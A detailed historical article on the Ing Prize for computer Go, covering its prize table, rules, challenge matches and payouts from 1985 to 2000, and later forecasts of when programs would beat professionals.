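# The Ing Prize for Computer Go, 1985 to 2000

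## The offer: Ing Chang-ki, the rules and the table of prizes

The Ing Prize was a set of cash prizes for computer programs that could beat human players at Go, the East Asian board game. The Taiwanese industrialist Ing Chang-ki and his foundation offered it from the mid-1980s until the end of 2000. The largest prize, for winning a seven-game match on even terms, was 40 million New Taiwan dollars (NT$), well over a million US dollars. Smaller prizes, starting at NT$100,000, were available for programs that won with a head start. Programs won only the four smallest prizes.

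The fullest accounts of the terms come from people who entered or hosted the yearly tournament, not from the foundation. David Fotland, an American programmer who competed in most years, published the table of prizes on his website, Smart Games. The British Go Association hosted the tournament in London in November 1998, and the archive site computer-go.info has a copy of that year's rules. These and other accounts conflict on who the opponents were for the top prizes, whether there was a prize at 10 stones, and when the offer began.

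### The game and its handicaps

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. A stone stays in place unless the opponent surrounds and captures it, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Black has the advantage of moving first, so White receives extra points, called komi. *Ing's Goe Rules* (Ing, 1996) fixed komi at 8 points and gave drawn games to Black.

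Amateurs hold kyu or dan ranks. Kyu grades count down to 1 as a player improves, then dan grades count up. Professionals have a separate dan scale. When two players differ in strength, the weaker one takes Black and starts with several stones already on the board. By the usual convention, each stone makes up for one rank, so a 2-kyu player takes three stones from a 2-dan. The handicap at which two players win about equally often therefore measures the gap between them.

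The easiest match in Ing's table gave the program 17 stones, usually against children or teenagers of about amateur 5-dan or 6-dan strength. A person who needs 17 stones against a 6-dan is about 12 kyu, which is past beginner level but well below a good club player. On Ing's scale, which puts amateur dan grades only half a move apart, that person would be two or three grades weaker.

Handicaps measure programs less reliably than they measure people. According to the list of games between humans and programs on computer-go.info, someone who keeps playing the same program can improve against it by nine stones or more. In 1995 Handtalk, a program by the Chinese chemistry professor Chen Zhixing, beat two of three trainee professionals who gave it 13 stones. Three years later Jean-loup Gailly, an amateur 5-kyu, gave it 20 stones and won. Gailly played the commercial version, which may have been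 weaker, but he had also spent many games looking for its faults. The trainees had played Handtalk only once before. Ing Prize matches therefore make a program look stronger than it was, because its opponents were strong players who hardly knew it.

### Ing and his foundation

Ing (1916 to 1997) came from Cicheng, near Ningbo in the Chinese province of Zhejiang. He started as a bank clerk in Shanghai and moved to Taipei in 1949. According to the short biography in his rule book, he spent thirty years in banking and thirty in industry, and founded a wool company, a chemical works, a food company and a finance house. Taiwan Today credits him with leading the effort that gave Taiwan a professional Go system in the early 1980s. In 1988 he founded the first major international tournament for professionals, which is also called the Ing Cup. Its prize was US$400,000, a world-class sum at the time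 according to *Korea's First Go Car Parade* in Asia Business Daily. The computer Ing Cup was a separate, yearly contest between programs.

Ing set up the Ing Chang-ki Wei-Chi Educational Foundation in 1983 to promote Go, which is called wei-chi in Chinese, and his new rules for it. He had begun work on the rules in 1973 and was still revising them in 1996. He objected that the traditional rules left some positions to the judgment of authorities, and that players had lost games on such rulings. Ing's rules settle disputes about whether stones are alive by having the players continue the game, and they count both stones and surrounded points as territory. He wanted schools to teach the game as a subject. He spelled its name "Goe", a blend of the Japanese "Go" and the Chinese "Ge", which is why the tournament's name often has an extra "e".

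Every program in the computer Ing Cup had to play by these rules, so the contest served both of the foundation's aims. In a preface to the rule book, the Go writer K'ung Ch'ing-Lung also argued that Ing's way of counting was easier to program than the Japanese way.

### The prizes

The foundation counted handicaps in moves, so its number is one lower than the number of stones. Under Ing's rules a game starts from an empty board, and White gives a handicap by passing. In a two-move handicap, White passes after each of Black's first two stones and plays only after the third. Other Go players would call this a three-stone handicap. The table below gives Fotland's figures, with the handicaps also converted into stones.

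| Handicap in moves | Handicap in stones | Wins needed | Prize (NT$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 17 | 2 of 3 | 100,000 |
| 14 | 15 | 2 of 3 | 150,000 |
| 12 | 13 | 2 of 3 | 200,000 |
| 10 | 11 | 2 of 3 | 250,000 |
| 8 | 9 | 2 of 3 | 400,000 |
| 7 | 8 | 2 of 3 | 550,000 |
| 6 | 7 | 2 of 3 | 700,000 |
| 5 | 6 | 2 of 3 | 850,000 |
| 4 | 5 | 2 of 3 | 1,000,000 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 of 3 | 2,000,000 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 of 3 | 5,000,000 |
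| 1 | 2 | 2 of 3 | 10,000,000 |
| First play | None; program always Black | 3 of 5 | 20,000,000 |
| Even | None; players alternate colours | 4 of 7 | 40,000,000 |

In the "first play" match, the program moved first in every game. It seems to have given no komi in return, since the 1998 rules mention Black giving back 8 points only under the even match. On Ing's scale, 8 points are worth one move.

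The fourteen prizes add up to NT$81.2 million. They rise by NT$50,000 a stage down to 11 stones and by NT$150,000 a stage from 9 stones to 5. After that, each prize is at least double the one before. The last three stages, for programs within two stones of a strong young amateur or better, account for NT$70 million, or 86 percent of the total. The four prizes that programs won add up to NT$700,000, less than 1 percent.

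The top prize was worth US$1.54 million at about 26 Taiwan dollars to the US dollar, roughly the rate of the early 1990s. By 2000 the rate was about 31 and the same sum was worth US$1.29 million. The change in the exchange rate explains most of the disagreement among English-language accounts. Fotland gives US$1.6 million, the London organisers of 1998 wrote of "over US$1,000,000", and the Taipei Times (2006) rounded it to US$1 million.

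A program that won a stage did not necessarily receive the whole prize. In a report for computer-go.info on the 1995 tournament, Fotland wrote that Handtalk won two of three games at 15 stones and received NT$100,000, then won two of three at 13 stones and received NT$133,333. Each payment is two thirds of the sum in the table. The foundation apparently paid a third of the listed prize for each game won, at least in three-game matches, so a program would have had to win all three games to receive the full sum.

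Separately from the Ing Prize, the computer Ing Cup awarded money for beating other programs: NT$200,000 for first place, NT$40,000 for second and NT$20,000 for third. First place paid as much as the 13-stone prize, so the tournament was the easier way to win money until a program could win at 11 stones.

### From the qualifier to the challenge match

To get a match, a program had to win the computer Ing Cup, which usually took place in November. On Smart Games, Fotland describes how programs usually got in. The top three programs of one year were automatically invited the next year. Other programmers mailed their programs to Taiwan in August or September, where the organisers played them against three test programs, and a program that beat two of the three qualified. The foundation paid the full air fare for the previous winner and for any qualifier whose program beat the previous winner's,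 and half the fare for some others. A few local entries brought the field to between 12 and 16 programs, which played five to seven rounds over two days.

The way programs qualified varied over the years. Computer-go.info's list of past tournaments includes separate qualifiers in Europe, Japan and North America for 1988. The foundation and the computer maker Acer sponsored the US championship as a preliminary from 1988 to 1990, according to Smart Games' *The United States Computer Go Championship*. In 1998 the London organisers admitted any program they judged strong enough, and programmers sent in copies beforehand for testing, according to the British Go Association's *1998 Ing Computer Goe Congress* (1998).

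The winning program went on to a challenge match against human players. Under the 1998 rules, it started at the lowest stage that no computer had yet won. It played three players under 16, appointed by the foundation, at that stage's handicap, and needed two wins to take the stage. It then played another match at the next stage, and continued until it lost. Under these rules, one program could go from the lowest open stage to the NT$40 million prize in a single visit. The organisers did not always schedule the next match, though; according to a note in the rules, they apparently failed to do so in 1997.

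Each stage paid out only once. A new program did not have to repeat what an older one had done, but a weaker program could no longer earn anything by winning at a handicap whose prize had been claimed. If the strongest program lost that year's tournament between programs, it could not play the humans, however well it might have done against them.

Each side had one hour per game at the handicap stages, two hours for first play and three for the even match. Ing's system then allowed a player to take more time for a penalty in points. In a one-hour game, the penalty was two points for every extra ten minutes, and a player who went past ninety minutes lost the game. The London organisers took ten minutes off these limits for programs that did not support the Go Modem Protocol, a standard for passing moves between machines, because somebody had to enter their moves by hand. Programmers could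 modify their programs between games. Fotland adds that the judge could end a game after move 250 if the result was obvious. The title page of the rules used in the contest, however, has the words "Absolutely No Adjudication".

Human players could also win prizes for beating the program. The young opponents were offered Go scholarships. For the top two stages, the foundation set aside 5 percent of the program's prize for winning professionals, which works out to NT$1 million for first play and NT$2 million for the even match.

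### Who the opponents were

Accounts differ over whom the program had to beat for the top prize. Fotland wrote that it was a top professional. *1998 ING Cup*, a background page for journalists on computer-go.info, says it was a newly qualified Taiwanese professional. The organisers' press page for the same event, also on computer-go.info, and the British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs* both say the program faced the same three "inseis" in every match up to the million-dollar one. These were trainee professionals about as strong as an amateur 6-dan.

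The 1998 rules mostly settle who the opponents were. They specified under-16 players for the stages with handicap stones, and "a professional player to be selected by the Ing Foundation" for first play and the even match. So by 1998 at least, no program could have won the top prize by beating trainees. The rules set no rank for the professional, so the foundation could choose anyone from a newly qualified player to a champion. The London press page probably explains some of the confusion, since it describes inseis as recently qualified professionals, when they are still trying to qualify.

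The foundation's choice of professional could have changed the difficulty of the top prize by about two stones, because on Ing's scale the highest professional grade gives the lowest a handicap of one move, or two stones. The step up to that prize was also larger than it looks in the table. A program that had beaten teenagers with a two-stone handicap would next have had to play a professional without one, and win three games instead of two.

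### Whether there was a stage at 10 stones

The London organisers announced that the 1998 winner would play at 10 stones, listed in their rules as the "9 move level (10 handicap stones)". On their press page, they explained that this was because Handtalk had won with 11 stones the year before. Fotland's table has no such stage. It goes from ten moves (11 stones) straight to eight (9 stones).

Fotland's version is almost certainly right. The London rules end with a list of the remaining matches, which has eight handicap stages, from 9 stones down to 2. These correspond to Fotland's stages of eight moves down to one. The last tournament, in November 2000, also supports his version. *2000 Ing Computer Goe World Championships*, on computer-go.info, records that the winning program, Wulu, played its human opponents at nine stones. No program had won a stage since Handtalk in 1997, so if there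 had been a prize at 10 stones, it would still have been open and Wulu would have had to play for it first. The organisers in London seem to have taken one stone off the previous year's handicap instead of the two that the table takes off.

### When the offer began

Sources differ on when the prize began, implying 1985, 1986 or 1987. The tournament between programs is the oldest part. Boon (2013), a Dutch programmer who won it three times, says the first was held in Taipei in 1985, though he warns that his article relies largely on memory. Computer-go.info's *1985 World Computer Go Championship*, based on information from Fotland, agrees. Eight programs took part, six of them from Taiwan, and the winner received US$2,500. They played on small 9-by-9 boards, and there is no mention of a match against a person.

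Such a match had taken place by November 1986. The foundation's secretary, Y.C. Yang, sent that year's results to the magazine *Computer Go*, and computer-go.info reproduces the printed report. On the full-sized board, a human player beat a computer in a challenge game at "16 stones". The foundation also gives the handicap for the lowest stage of the Ing Prize as 16 moves. Because the report came from the foundation, "16 stones" probably meant 16 moves, which is 17 stones by the ordinary count. If so, the bottom row of the table was already in use.

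The 1987 start date comes from a later numbering. The University of Alberta's *Computer Go Game Records* calls the 1987 Taipei meeting the first International Computer Go Congress, and the British Go Association's history also starts the series that year. But a report on the 2000 tournament calls it the fifteenth, which puts the first in 1986. The contest between programs therefore goes back to 1985, and the challenge to human players to 1986 at the latest. None of these accounts gives a date for the NT$40 million offer, and the foundation may have added the upper rows of the table later.

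The top prize was on offer only through the year 2000. Fotland listed that deadline, and after the 1999 Shanghai tournament he wrote in a report on computer-go.info that programmers had one more chance to win the prize.

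## The challenge matches and the end of the offer

After the human player's win in 1986, the next recorded match for the Ing Prize was in 1988. From then until 2000, programs won 4 of 13 recorded matches and 10 of 35 games. They lost every game in the last three matches, which were played at nine stones.

The table combines computer-go.info's list of games between humans and programs with Martin Müller's notes on his game records at the University of Alberta. Müller is a computer scientist who also entered his own program. Each score lists the program's wins first.

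| Year | Program | Opponents | Handicap in stones | Score | Prize (NT$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Codan | One player, Hsiah | 17 | 0–1 | None |
| 1989 | Goliath | A 16-year-old 6-dan | 17 | 0–1 | None |
| 1991 | Goliath | Three young 5-dans | 17 | 3–0 | 100,000 |
| 1991 | Goliath | Three young 5-dans | 15 | 0–3 | None |
| 1993 | Handtalk | Three 12-year-old 3-dans | 15 | 1–2 | None |
| 1994 | Go Intellect | Three top youth players | 15 | 0–3 | None |
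| 1995 | Handtalk | Youth champions aged 9, 10 and 10 | 15 | 2–1 | 150,000 listed, 100,000 paid |
| 1995 | Handtalk | Youth champions aged 9, 10 and 10 | 13 | 2–1 | 200,000 listed, 133,333 paid |
| 1996 | Handtalk | Three young players | 11 | 0–3 | None |
| 1997 | Handtalk | Three Taiwanese trainees | 11 | 2–1 | 250,000 listed, payment unknown |
| 1998 | Many Faces of Go | Three Taiwanese trainees | 9 | 0–3 | None |
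| 1999 | Go4++ | Three Taiwanese trainees, strong 6-dans | 9 | 0–3 | None |
| 2000 | Wulu | Three young dan players | 9 | 0–3 | None |

Neither source has a result for 1987, 1990 or 1992. Goliath won the tournament between programs in 1990. If it then played at 17 stones, it must have lost, because that prize was still open a year later. In 1995 Fotland counted four earlier attempts at 15 stones, with a question mark after the number, but the table has only three. The fourth was probably in 1992, when Go Intellect won the tournament in Tokyo.

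### The 17-stone prize

Codan, a Japanese program, won all four of its games in the 1988 tournament. Its author then resigned the game against the human player. Müller could not see why, but guessed that the author had forgotten that Ing's rules count stones as well as territory, which made Black's 17 handicap stones worth 17 points. If Müller is right, Codan might otherwise have won that game, three years before any program took the prize.

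In 1989, Mark Boon's program Goliath lost to a 16-year-old 6-dan. Müller's note on the game is "Boy wins easily". He gives the human winner's name as Hsiah for 1988 and Shia for 1989, which may be two spellings of the same player's name.

Goliath competed again in Singapore in 1991. It won all its games against other programs, then all three against young 5-dans at 17 stones, which earned Boon NT$100,000. At 15 stones it lost all three. A two-stone difference in handicap would not normally turn three wins into three losses. Luck may explain some of the change, and the opponents had just had a chance to see how the program played.

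### Chen Zhixing and Handtalk

Handtalk won the other three prizes. Its author, Chen Zhixing, was born in 1931 and was a professor of chemistry at Zhongshan University in Guangzhou until he retired in 1991, according to the press notes in computer-go.info's *1998 Ing Computer Goe Cup* (1998). Handtalk finished sixth in the computer Ing Cup in 1991 and second in 1992. It then won in 1993, 1995, 1996 and 1997, and also won the first three FOST Cups, a Japanese tournament, according to the University of Alberta's *Computer Go Tournament Results*.

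Chen played at about amateur 5-dan and knew professionals he could ask for advice. According to a story in *電腦圍棋四十年* ("Forty Years of Computer Go"), by three Taiwanese Go programmers, 顏, 嚴 and 許, he started by asking colleagues in computing which programming language ran fastest. They told him assembly language, a notation very close to the processor's own instructions, so he wrote the whole program in it. The three programmers think it may be the only Go program written entirely in assembly.

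Handtalk first competed for the Ing Prize in Chengdu in 1993 and won one of three games against 12-year-old 3-dans with a 15-stone handicap. In 1994, Ken Chen's Go Intellect finished ahead of Handtalk and Many Faces of Go only on tie-break, so it played the match against the humans. It lost all three games.

### Seoul, 1995

Fotland's report for computer-go.info on the 1995 tournament is the best account of a challenge match. Only ten programs entered, perhaps in part because invitations to the qualifier had gone out late. Handtalk won all five of its games, though it beat Go Intellect and Go4++ by only nine points each. The organisers dropped the sixth round because the first three places were already clear.

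Handtalk then played three youth champions simultaneously at 15 stones. The children had a few minutes to practise first. Handtalk seemed to be doing very well until about move 100, when a reporter stepped on the main power cord and shut down all the computers.

The organisers restarted all three games from the beginning. Under the London rules of 1998, they would have resumed each game from where it stopped, if the programs could do so. The restart probably hurt Handtalk, because it had to give up three promising positions and its opponents had already seen it play about a hundred moves. Handtalk still won the match, losing to the 9-year-old and beating the two 10-year-olds.

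The program went straight on to the 13-stone match and again won two of three games. The organisers postponed the 11-stone match to the following year, so they did not apply the later rule that a program keeps playing until it loses.

### Eleven stones

Over the next two years, Handtalk had opposite results at the same handicap. In Guangzhou in 1996, it won all six games against other programs, the closest by 21 points, but lost all three against the humans. In his report for computer-go.info, Fotland attributed the losses to the human players being "quite strong" that year.

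Handtalk was less dominant in San Francisco in 1997, where it finished with eight wins and one loss, the same as Go4++. But it then beat two of three Taiwanese trainees at 11 stones, in what Müller called "good games". The program may have improved over the year, but its results against other programs do not suggest a large jump. Different opponents or luck could explain the change just as well.

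Chen founded a company in 1997 to develop Go software and popularise the game. He wrote that he was its general manager "almost only in name" and spent most of his time programming. He replaced about a third of Handtalk's engine and renamed the program Goemate. The new version was weaker at first, winning only a third of the more than fifty test games it played against the old one before September 1998.

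### Nine stones

Fotland's Many Faces of Go won the November 1998 tournament in London on tie-break, after it and Wulu both finished with six wins and one loss. Goemate came fourth. Many Faces of Go then played the trainees at nine stones and lost all three games. A year later in Shanghai, Go4++, by the British programmer Michael Reiss, won all six of its tournament games but also lost its challenge match 0–3.

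The last challenger was Wulu, from Chen's company. His daughter, Chen Guobao, was the program's main author until 1996. Lei Xiuyu, a former professional Go player, then took over, and Chen spent a little of his time instructing the team.

Wulu unexpectedly won the tournament in Guiyang in November 2000. Goemate had won all five of its games on the first day and had beaten Wulu by 110 points. On the second day it defended a corner wrongly against KCC Igo, a North Korean program, and then lost to Go Intellect from a winning position. According to the two accounts of the tournament on computer-go.info, similar blunders decided several important games. Losing programs made hopeless late invasions, and their opponents failed to answer them. Fotland still thought Goemate was the strongest program there. Wulu played the challenge match and lost all three games.

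Accounts differ on whom the program lost to. The site's list of games has three Taiwanese trainees, but one account of the tournament describes "local dan-level youngsters". The second description probably comes from someone who was in Guiyang, but it does not establish how strong the last three opponents were.

Chen kept working on his program, which won the 2005 Computer Olympiad under its old name, Handtalk. He later developed cancer, and the program stopped improving. He died in 2008.

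### How much the foundation paid

The list on computer-go.info gives the winnings as the full sums in the prize table, which add up to NT$700,000. Fotland's figures for 1995 point to a lower total, because they are proportional to the number of games Handtalk won.

Fotland was competing in Seoul, and a figure like NT$133,333 is hard to explain except as the result of dividing by three. The sums in the list may have been copied from the prize table. If the foundation always paid in proportion, Goliath received its full NT$100,000 for winning 3–0, Handtalk received about NT$166,667 in 1997, and the total was NT$500,000.

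That is the more likely total, but only the two payments in 1995 support it directly. It is also right only if a program had to win the match to earn anything. If the foundation had paid for each game won, Handtalk would have earned NT$50,000 for its one win in 1993, but nobody mentions such a payment.

At 1990s exchange rates, the programmers therefore won between US$16,000 and US$27,000 in total from the Ing Prize. Chen's share was NT$400,000 or NT$600,000. He probably won more by beating other programs, since his four first places would come to NT$800,000 if the foundation paid NT$200,000 for first place in 1993, as it did later.

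### What the results can measure

A three-game match is a weak test. A program with an even chance of winning each game would lose all three one time in eight. A program that won only a third of its games would win the match 26 percent of the time. It could also try again, because each stage stayed open until a program won it. With four tries, it would have about a 70 percent chance of winning at least one match. So Handtalk's win at 15 stones, after three or four failures by various programs, does not mean that 15 stones was a fair handicap.

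The losses at nine stones are stronger evidence because there were nine of them. A program with a one-in-three chance of winning each game would lose nine in a row less than 3 percent of the time. Three programs played these games, but they were close in strength. The best programs of 1998 to 2000 were almost certainly more than nine stones weaker than the young players they faced.

It is harder to say how strong those young players were. By the usual count, a program taking 15 stones faces a task three stones harder against a 6-dan than against a 3-dan. Judged by grade alone, Handtalk failed an easier test in 1993 than Goliath did in 1991. But a child's grade can be misleading. According to the British Go Association's *Computer / Human Go Challenge*, a six-year-old Chinese boy, Liao Xingwen, came to London as a 2-dan in August 2000 and played like a European 4-dan. The 12-year-old 3-dans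 of 1993 may also have been stronger than their grade.

Liao's two games against Go4++ also show how quickly a person can adjust to a program. In the first, an even game, some of the program's moves surprised him, and he thought they might be tricks. Once he realised they were bad moves, he grew more confident and won by 54½ points. He then gave the program a nine-stone handicap and won by seven points. Most of the Ing Prize opponents had to make the same adjustment during the prize games themselves.

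People who already knew how programs went wrong could give far larger handicaps. Jean-loup Gailly's 20-stone win in 1998 was probably against Go++, the commercial version of Reiss's program. The introduction to the list on computer-go.info names Handtalk as his opponent, but the entries show that he beat Handtalk at 17 stones and Go++ at 20. Even the 17-stone win is hard to reconcile with the Ing Prize results. Gailly was a 5-kyu, about ten ranks below a 6-dan. If Handtalk was a fair match for 6-dan trainees at 11 stones, it should have been about one stone weaker than Gailly, yet he beat it after giving it 17.

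Müller, an amateur 6-dan, gave Many Faces of Go 29 stones at the US Go Congress in August 1998 and won by six points. He describes the game in the University of Alberta paper *Two Representative Computer Go Games*. He began by scattering stones around the board to look for weaknesses, and the program defended well. Then a confused fight in one corner left one of the program's large groups without enough space to live, and the program used too many moves trying to save it. Much later he killed a second group, which had two areas that each looked safe but depended on each other.

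Müller thought most of the program's moves were reasonable. Its main problem was fighting a stronger player on equal terms when it could have played slow, safe moves and kept most of its lead. Three months later the same program won the computer Ing Cup.

Familiarity may not be the whole explanation, because some people may also have been much better than others at beating computers. In July 1997 the professional Janice Kim gave Handtalk 25 stones in an exhibition game at an artificial intelligence conference and won by a few points. Four months later Handtalk beat two trainees who gave it 11. A professional is stronger than a trainee, but not by 14 stones, though there is no record of how well Kim knew the program.

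Chen's program could also look stronger than the Ing Prize results suggest. The London organisers told journalists in 1998 that Handtalk had beaten a 10-year-old 3-dan without a handicap. Chen corrected them, saying that the program was Goemate and that the girl, Saori Ishihara, was a 3-dan only at her club; the Japan Go Association had ranked her 1-dan. He added that she was bad at reading whether groups of stones would live or die. A program level with an ordinary 1-dan would need a handicap of about five stones against a 6-dan. Many Faces of Go, which finished ahead of Goemate that November, lost three games with a nine-stone handicap.

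### The end of the offer

When Wulu lost its third game in Guiyang, ten of the fourteen stages, worth NT$80.5 million in total, were still open. One tournament report mentions an unconfirmed rumour that the competition would continue for another ten years. There is no record of any later match for the Ing Prize.

Accounts differ on whether the foundation held another tournament between programs after 2000. Fotland's text on Smart Games puts the last one in 2001, but the results on the same page end with Guiyang in 2000, as do the lists from the University of Alberta and computer-go.info. Those two sources list a separate Guiyang International Go Festival in 2001, which Wulu won, though one gives ten entrants and the other three. Fotland may have been thinking of that event, or of a 2001 tournament in Pennsylvania sponsored by the similarly named Intelligent Go Foundation.

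Other sponsors were already taking over the contests between programs. In March 2001 the Korean company Garosu.com paid for a tournament in Seoul with a first prize of about US$13,000, more than the computer Ing Cup had offered. The version of Goemate that had come second in Guiyang won all seven games in the final. It then played a nine-stone game with Seo Bongsu, a professional 9-dan, who awarded it a Korean 9-kyu diploma, according to computer-go.info's *2001 Garosu Cup, Seoul Korea* (2001).

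Ing died in 1997, and his death did not end the offer. It is sometimes claimed that the offer lapsed because he died in 2000. The British Go Association's *General News 1997* (1997) reported that he had died on 27 August 1997, aged 84. That age does not fit a birth in 1916, but the London organisers confirmed the year of death in 1998, when they wrote that he had "died last year" and that his foundation was now funding the event. The foundation paid for four more tournaments after his death, including the one at which Handtalk won the 11-stone prize.

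The deadline was also older than that prize. Fotland listed the deadline on his website next to a notice that "this year's match" would be at ten moves, or 11 stones, for NT$250,000. He must have written the notice before Handtalk won that match in November 1997. If he added the deadline at the same time, the foundation had chosen 2000 before Ing died or within about eleven weeks afterward.

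## What the sponsor, programmers and researchers expected

Ing may have chosen the deadline himself, since it was already public four weeks before his death. On 29 July 1997, George Johnson mentioned it in The New York Times article *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* and joked that programmers hoped for an extension of "another century or two".

Neither Ing nor his foundation is known to have said when they expected a program to win. Other people made forecasts, most of which can now be checked against what happened. AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat a professional without a handicap in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world.

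### Forecasts made before the deadline

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote, in a passage reprinted by the British Go Association, that Go would be harder to program than chess because its principles were "more qualitative and mysterious". A programmer would have to formalise those principles, as most entrants in the computer Ing Cup later tried to do, or "design a learning programme". Good gave no date, but he was right that Go would be harder. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, almost nineteen years before AlphaGo, which learned from examples, beat Lee.

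In 1990, Allis, van den Herik and Herschberg (1991), in *Which games will survive?*, predicted how well programs would play various games in 2000, the year the offer ended. According to Tsan-sheng Hsu's summary in *Games solved* (2013), they expected chess programs to equal the world champion and Go programs to be at amateur level on the full board. Both predictions came true. The Go prediction was fairly safe, since "amateur" was the lowest of five categories and covered a huge range of strength. Still, anyone who agreed with it in 1990 would have expected the foundation to keep its NT$40 million.

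The best-known forecast is much more pessimistic. Piet Hut, an astrophysicist in Princeton and a fan of Go, told The New York Times in 1997 that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at the game, "maybe even longer". He thought a reasonably intelligent beginner could beat every existing program after a few months. A program beat Lee less than nineteen years later. When AlphaGo's first win became public, Smithsonian Magazine's *Google's New AI Can Beat Human Champions at the Game of Go* quoted Hut as an example of what people had believed.

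Hut was not typical. Three weeks after Hut's remark appeared, Hal Finney (1997) reported in the mailing-list post *Re: Computers and games* that players of the Foresight Exchange, an online betting game, gave a computer about a 60 percent chance of becoming Go champion before 2020. Finney took this to mean that it was unlikely to happen soon. The players were much closer than Hut, although a single outcome cannot prove a 60 percent estimate right.

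One reason for pessimism was that brute-force search, the method behind Deep Blue, looked hopeless for Go. A chess player has about 35 legal moves to choose from, and a Go player about 200. The New York Times calculated that a Go computer as fast as Deep Blue would need a year and a half to look as far ahead for a single move. Fotland told the paper that brute-force search was "completely and utterly worthless for Go".

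The London organisers of the 1998 tournament wrote on their press page at computer-go.info that they saw "little prospect" of a program winning the top Ing prize "for at least ten years". They were right, since in 2008 the best programs still needed a handicap of eight or nine stones against professionals.

Their estimate also fits the challenge match results up to then. Programs had gone from winning with 17 stones in 1991 to winning with 11 in 1997, or about one stone a year. At that pace they would have reached even terms with the trainees around 2008. But the organisers were British Go players hosting the event for a year, and they may not have shared the foundation's view.

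### The Cook and Tromp bet

In 1997 Darren Cook, a British software developer, surveyed programmers and others about when a program would reach amateur 1-dan. According to a blog post, *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012), he also asked when one would beat the world champion. John Tromp, a Dutch researcher then ranked 1-kyu, thought the answers were too optimistic. He wondered whether people would stand by them with $1,000 at stake, and offered to bet that no program would beat him in a ten-game match before 2011. Cook accepted the bet.

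The bet concerned a much lower level of play than the top of Ing's table. Handtalk's win at 11 stones that November put it at about 6-kyu, five ranks below Tromp, by the method of computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*. If programs had kept gaining a rank a year, they would have caught up with him in about 2002.

The two men left the match until the last four days of 2010 and scheduled seven games instead of ten, in London. The original terms allowed any program on any hardware that Cook could bring to the playing site. The men later agreed that a $5,000 limit was reasonable, and then that Cook could use a remote computer from the third game on, according to computer-go.info.

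By then Tromp had become a European 2-dan, so Cook needed a stronger program than he would have in 1997. He could not use Zen, probably the best program available, because its author did not want it to take part. In an online poll, *The Shodan Go Bet*, 22 of 36 voters picked Tromp and seven picked the computer. Tromp beat Fotland's Many Faces of Go 4–0 and won the bet.

Zen beat Tromp 3–1 in a rerun in January 2012, running on a single machine with two six-core processors, according to computer-go.info. Tromp's prediction would therefore have been wrong if it had covered about one more year.

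Tromp might have lost in 2010 if he had played Zen. It already had a 3-dan rating on KGS, an online Go server where ranks are slightly easier to reach than in Europe, so it was probably close to his level. But Tromp would have had the advantage of being able to look for Zen's weaknesses in practice games, from which Zen would not have learned anything about him.

### Forecasts made after the deadline

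Some later forecasts still assumed that Go programs would have to work like chess programs. Bob Myers, who ran a website about Go, told the Taipei Times in 2006 that a chess-like approach would need about 10²⁷ times as much computing power for Go as for chess. If computing power doubled every eighteen months, a computer might be fast enough "sometime in the 22nd century".

Myers assumed that Go has four times as many possible moves at each turn as chess and that judging a position takes 100 times as long. Those figures give a factor of 10²⁷ only if a program looks about 41 moves ahead. Deep Blue usually looked 12 moves ahead, though it followed selected lines further. At 12 moves, Myers's method gives a factor of about 1.7 billion and a date around 2050. His forecast also covered only one approach, so AlphaGo did not prove it wrong.

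Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of Deep Blue's designers, thought the same approach could work much sooner. In IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007), he predicted that a machine of world-champion strength could be built within ten years. He had three ways to close the gap with chess:

- **Searching fewer moves.** A program can test a position by pretending to skip its turn. If it is still doing well, it can stop looking at that line. Hsu thought that this and an older shortcut would make the search in Go no larger than an ordinary chess search.
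- **Reusing results.** Fights in Go often take place in one part of the board. A program could work out once whether a group of stones lives, and use the answer again until something nearby changes.
- **Faster hardware.** Hsu expected a hundredfold gain from better chips, another from running 480 of them together and a third from ten more years of progress. The machine would be a million times as fast as Deep Blue.

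His prediction came true more than a year before his deadline, but he was wrong about the method. AlphaGo combined what it had learned from games with a search that sampled possible continuations, instead of checking every move to a fixed depth.

In 1968 David Levy bet £500 that he would not lose a chess match to a computer within ten years, and he won. In HuffPost UK's *The Games Computers Play*, written a month before AlphaGo played Lee, he recalled two of his predictions about Go. He had correctly predicted that no program would win a match against a professional by 1994. He had then expected programs to reach world-champion level in about 2035, almost two decades later than they did.

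Levy's reason was that strong players often cannot explain why a move is good, so programmers could not learn it from them. AlphaGo avoided this problem by learning from the positions and moves in recorded games, which nobody had to explain.

Many others seem to have shared Levy's view. Plaat (2020) writes in *Learning to Play* that experts in computer games had expected even grandmaster-level play to be at least ten years away. But he does not list their forecasts, and AlphaGo's win may have changed how people remember what experts believed.

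After AlphaGo beat its first professional, most people still expected Lee to win, and many predicted a score of 5–0, according to 顏 and colleagues. Estimates based on AlphaGo's play in October put its chance of winning each game at 5 to 10 percent, Nina Haikara reported in an interview with a member of its team. Even at 10 percent, it would have had less than a 1 percent chance of winning the match. But AlphaGo had kept training for five months, and its developers did not know how strong it had become.

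### What the offer implies

The NT$40 million prize is weaker evidence of what Ing expected than a stated probability or a bet would be. If Cook and Tromp were both betting to make money at even odds, Tromp must have thought he had a better than even chance, and Cook must have disagreed. Ing, by contrast, could not win money from the programmers if they failed, and he might have been happy to pay them if they succeeded.

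The size of the prize does not show how likely Ing thought a program was to win it, because nobody knows how much he valued the publicity or a program's success. The offer made sense to him if the value of the publicity plus the expected value of a success was greater than the expected payout. If he valued a success at least as much as the prize money, this was true at any probability of success. If he cared only about publicity, and valued it at NT$4 million, he needed to think that the chance of paying NT$40 million was below 10 percent.

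When Ing offered the prize, he may have thought a program could win it by 2000, he may have expected not to have to pay it, or he may mainly have wanted publicity for Go and his rules. The last two could easily both be true.

The foundation prepared for the possibility of a winner by setting detailed rules for the even match, including the professional's reward for winning. This suggests it was ready to hold the match, but it may still have considered that very unlikely to happen.

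The deadline is slightly better evidence of what the foundation expected. The foundation had little reason to set one if it was certain that no program would ever win, and if it badly wanted a winner, it had a reason to extend the deadline. It probably thought that a program might win eventually and did not want to owe the money indefinitely. Or it may have wanted an end date for its accounts and picked a round number.

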